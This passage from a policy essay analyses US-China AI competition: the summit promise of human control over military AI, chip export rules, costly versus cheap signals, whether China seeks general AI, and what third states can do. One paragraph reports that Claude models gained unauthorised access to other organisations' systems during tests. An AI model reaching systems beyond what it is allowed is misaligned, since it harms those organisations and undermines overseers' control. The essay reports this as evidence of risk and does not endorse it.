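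One of those statements covers every military decision and the other only major actions, so a small autonomous drone strike would violate the first but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would be involved, but would have less than 90 seconds for each and might not have time to notice a mistake.

Voice of America reported that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to a December article by Catherine Thorbecke, but that phrase could mean almost anything. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

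Xi and President Biden had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its published account of their meeting. The new understanding covers more weapons, but it is weaker because the two sides have not published a shared text that a rival, a journalist or a voter could hold them to.

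#### Cheap talk and costly acts

The chip rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, was the most expensive American act that week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's department therefore helped write the rule and also gave the public account of the promise.

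| Act or statement | Cheap or costly? | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Cheap | Willingness to talk |
| Incident channel | Cheap until someone uses it | Some concern about accidents |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Cheap | Very little without details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Cheap | A shared public position, but not how either army behaves |
| American rule on remote access | Costly to American suppliers | Determination to stay ahead |
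| China's avoidance of American chips | Costly to Chinese developers | Determination not to depend on the United States |
| American companies' reports of AI accidents | Costly to their reputations | That the danger is real |

The two governments have mostly signaled restraint through promises that are easy to make insincerely, while competing in ways that require sacrifice. The promises may still be sincere, but an analyst in either capital has better evidence of the rivalry than of the restraint.

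The companies' reports are an exception. In September, OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Writing in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, Chen mentions both reports and argues that no winner could escape the risks of AI. So at least one Chinese outlet has used these reports to warn of a shared danger, although they also show how capable American models are.

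#### How others read the signals

Reactions to the Shenzhen meeting were cautious. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip rule to test the relationship. Xi said that keeping up the momentum would depend on concrete action, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

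The American debate about slowing down had already created suspicion. In September, Trump and Johnson argued against losing the lead to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, but said that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. A Chinese reader could conclude that both sides of the debate wanted to keep China behind.

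That is roughly how Chinese experts interpreted it. Xin told Global Times that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, responding to the debate, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Because Global Times speaks for the party, these comments show what Beijing wants people to hear and may not reflect every official's private view. But the suspicion is reasonable on its face, because a state that promises to slow down only while it remains ahead is asking its rival to stay behind permanently.

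Amodei could reply that a leader would be foolish to pause if its rival would then overtake it. An offer that met both concerns would have to be reciprocal. For example, the United States could agree to delay certain training runs if China did the same and both sides allowed inspections of their computing sites. It could also ease some chip controls as China complied. China might believe this offer because the United States would be giving up part of its lead.

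American rhetoric about winning makes it harder to offer this. Trump repeated in September that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Chinese leaders who take that literally have more reason to gamble, and the United States has made no comparable effort to persuade them that a nuclear-armed China would remain secure after losing the race.

### What is China racing for?

#### The case that China wants general AI

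Many supporters of tighter controls think that China is trying to build general AI and will take the lead if it can. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the Communist Party is competitive near the frontier. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the best American models despite having far fewer chips, which takes skill and persistence. Horinger contains servers designed mainly for training and running large models. A government that wanted general AI would also have good reason to play down its ambitions.

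None of this proves that Beijing is seeking a decisive strategic advantage. Companies want better models because customers pay for them, and a laboratory can use distillation to stay close to the frontier without planning to pass it. The servers at Horinger could train a frontier model, but they could also answer questions from millions of users.

#### The case that China is running other races

Chan told Congress that general AI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026), he describes competition to make AI more efficient, spread it through the economy and build it into physical machines. China's large number of industrial robots fits this account. The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly argues that the two countries have different aims.

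Some American companies also had a financial interest in promoting the idea of a single race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI. Both won contracts with the Department of Defense, whose request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

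One weakness of this reading is that a country without enough chips has to be efficient whether or not it wants general AI. Chan attributes China's approach partly to such constraints and partly to Beijing's priorities. If constraints are the main reason, China may change course once Huawei can supply enough chips, and American controls would be delaying a race that has not fully begun. If priorities are the main reason, the controls may be provoking a country that was content to compete in other areas.

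#### The case for cooperation without slowing down

The two countries could also reduce some dangers while still competing. For instance, they could warn each other about an escaped AI agent without either country delaying its next model. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists says Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned about AI.

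This view is compatible with either account of China's aims. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline while building thousands of missiles. Such cooperation could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. It would do much less to deter a laggard that understood the danger and decided to accept it. Sharing some safety information would also help a rival build better systems.

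Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about the danger in public. At the September summit he stressed that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But warnings from the side that is behind are weak evidence of concern, because a general slowdown would help it catch up.

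#### Evidence that could settle it

China's conduct is more informative than its statements. These observations would help to distinguish a race for general AI from the other races.

| What to watch | If China is racing for general AI | If it is mainly running other races |
|---|---|---|
| New Huawei chips | Most go to a few huge training sites | Most go to sites that serve users and factories |
| Offers of better American chips | Chinese laboratories buy as many as they can | Beijing still protects its own chipmakers |
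| The best Chinese models | Developers stop releasing them, and the state restricts access | Developers continue to publish them |
| Leading researchers | They stop publishing and move to secret projects | They work openly on products and efficiency |
| An easing of the chip shortage | Spending moves to much larger training runs | Spending still goes mainly to cheap and practical systems |

Two of these already suggest that China does not see the race as urgent. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance within a few years would probably not discourage its laboratories from using the best chips available. It would probably not exempt open-source technology from its export controls either, since rivals can study anything that Chinese developers publish.

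Neither observation is conclusive. Beijing might expect a long race and prefer a delay now to depending on an enemy for chips. It may also value open models because they win foreign users while American companies keep their best models closed. The most useful test will come when China has enough chips to make a real choice, which may not happen before 2030, according to Epoch AI's forecast.

Testing for cooperation requires different evidence. The next real AI incident will show whether either government uses the channel, how soon it calls, and whether it discloses anything embarrassing to itself. A written definition of human control, with limits on the time a commander has for each decision, would also be more informative than another joint statement.

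For now, China seems capable of taking a dangerous shortcut but has not behaved like a state that expects to lose everything soon. That could change quickly if AI research in the United States became largely automated and the gap began to widen every month. The chip controls would widen it faster, so the more effective they are, the stronger the case for giving China some assurance about the outcome.

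### What weaker states can do

Most countries cannot compete with the United States or China at the frontier, but they have resources that both need. The Carnegie Endowment describes how Gulf states use their energy and capital to attract AI developers. A country that hosts data centres could require their operators to report serious accidents or to reserve some computing power for local universities and hospitals.

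The November rule shows how weak that position can be. Malaysia and Singapore had become useful to Chinese companies because they could host American chips, and Washington changed the terms with a single regulation. A host that serves only one side's customers is especially vulnerable. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China disrupt supply chains in other countries and make a global framework for AI safety harder to agree on.

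Third states can protect themselves by running openly released models on their own machines and by buying chips and cloud services from more than one supplier. They would have more influence as a group. If several states that host large data centres adopted the same safety tests for them, a developer could not escape the tests by moving from one of those states to another.

Other countries could also help the two rivals trust each other. A country acceptable to both could test models, investigate incidents or hold chips in escrow. This role would be hard for an ally of either side, or for a small state that either could threaten. Incident reports may be the easiest place to start, because a country whose hospitals or banks are damaged by a runaway AI system has a right to ask what happened, whichever rival built it.
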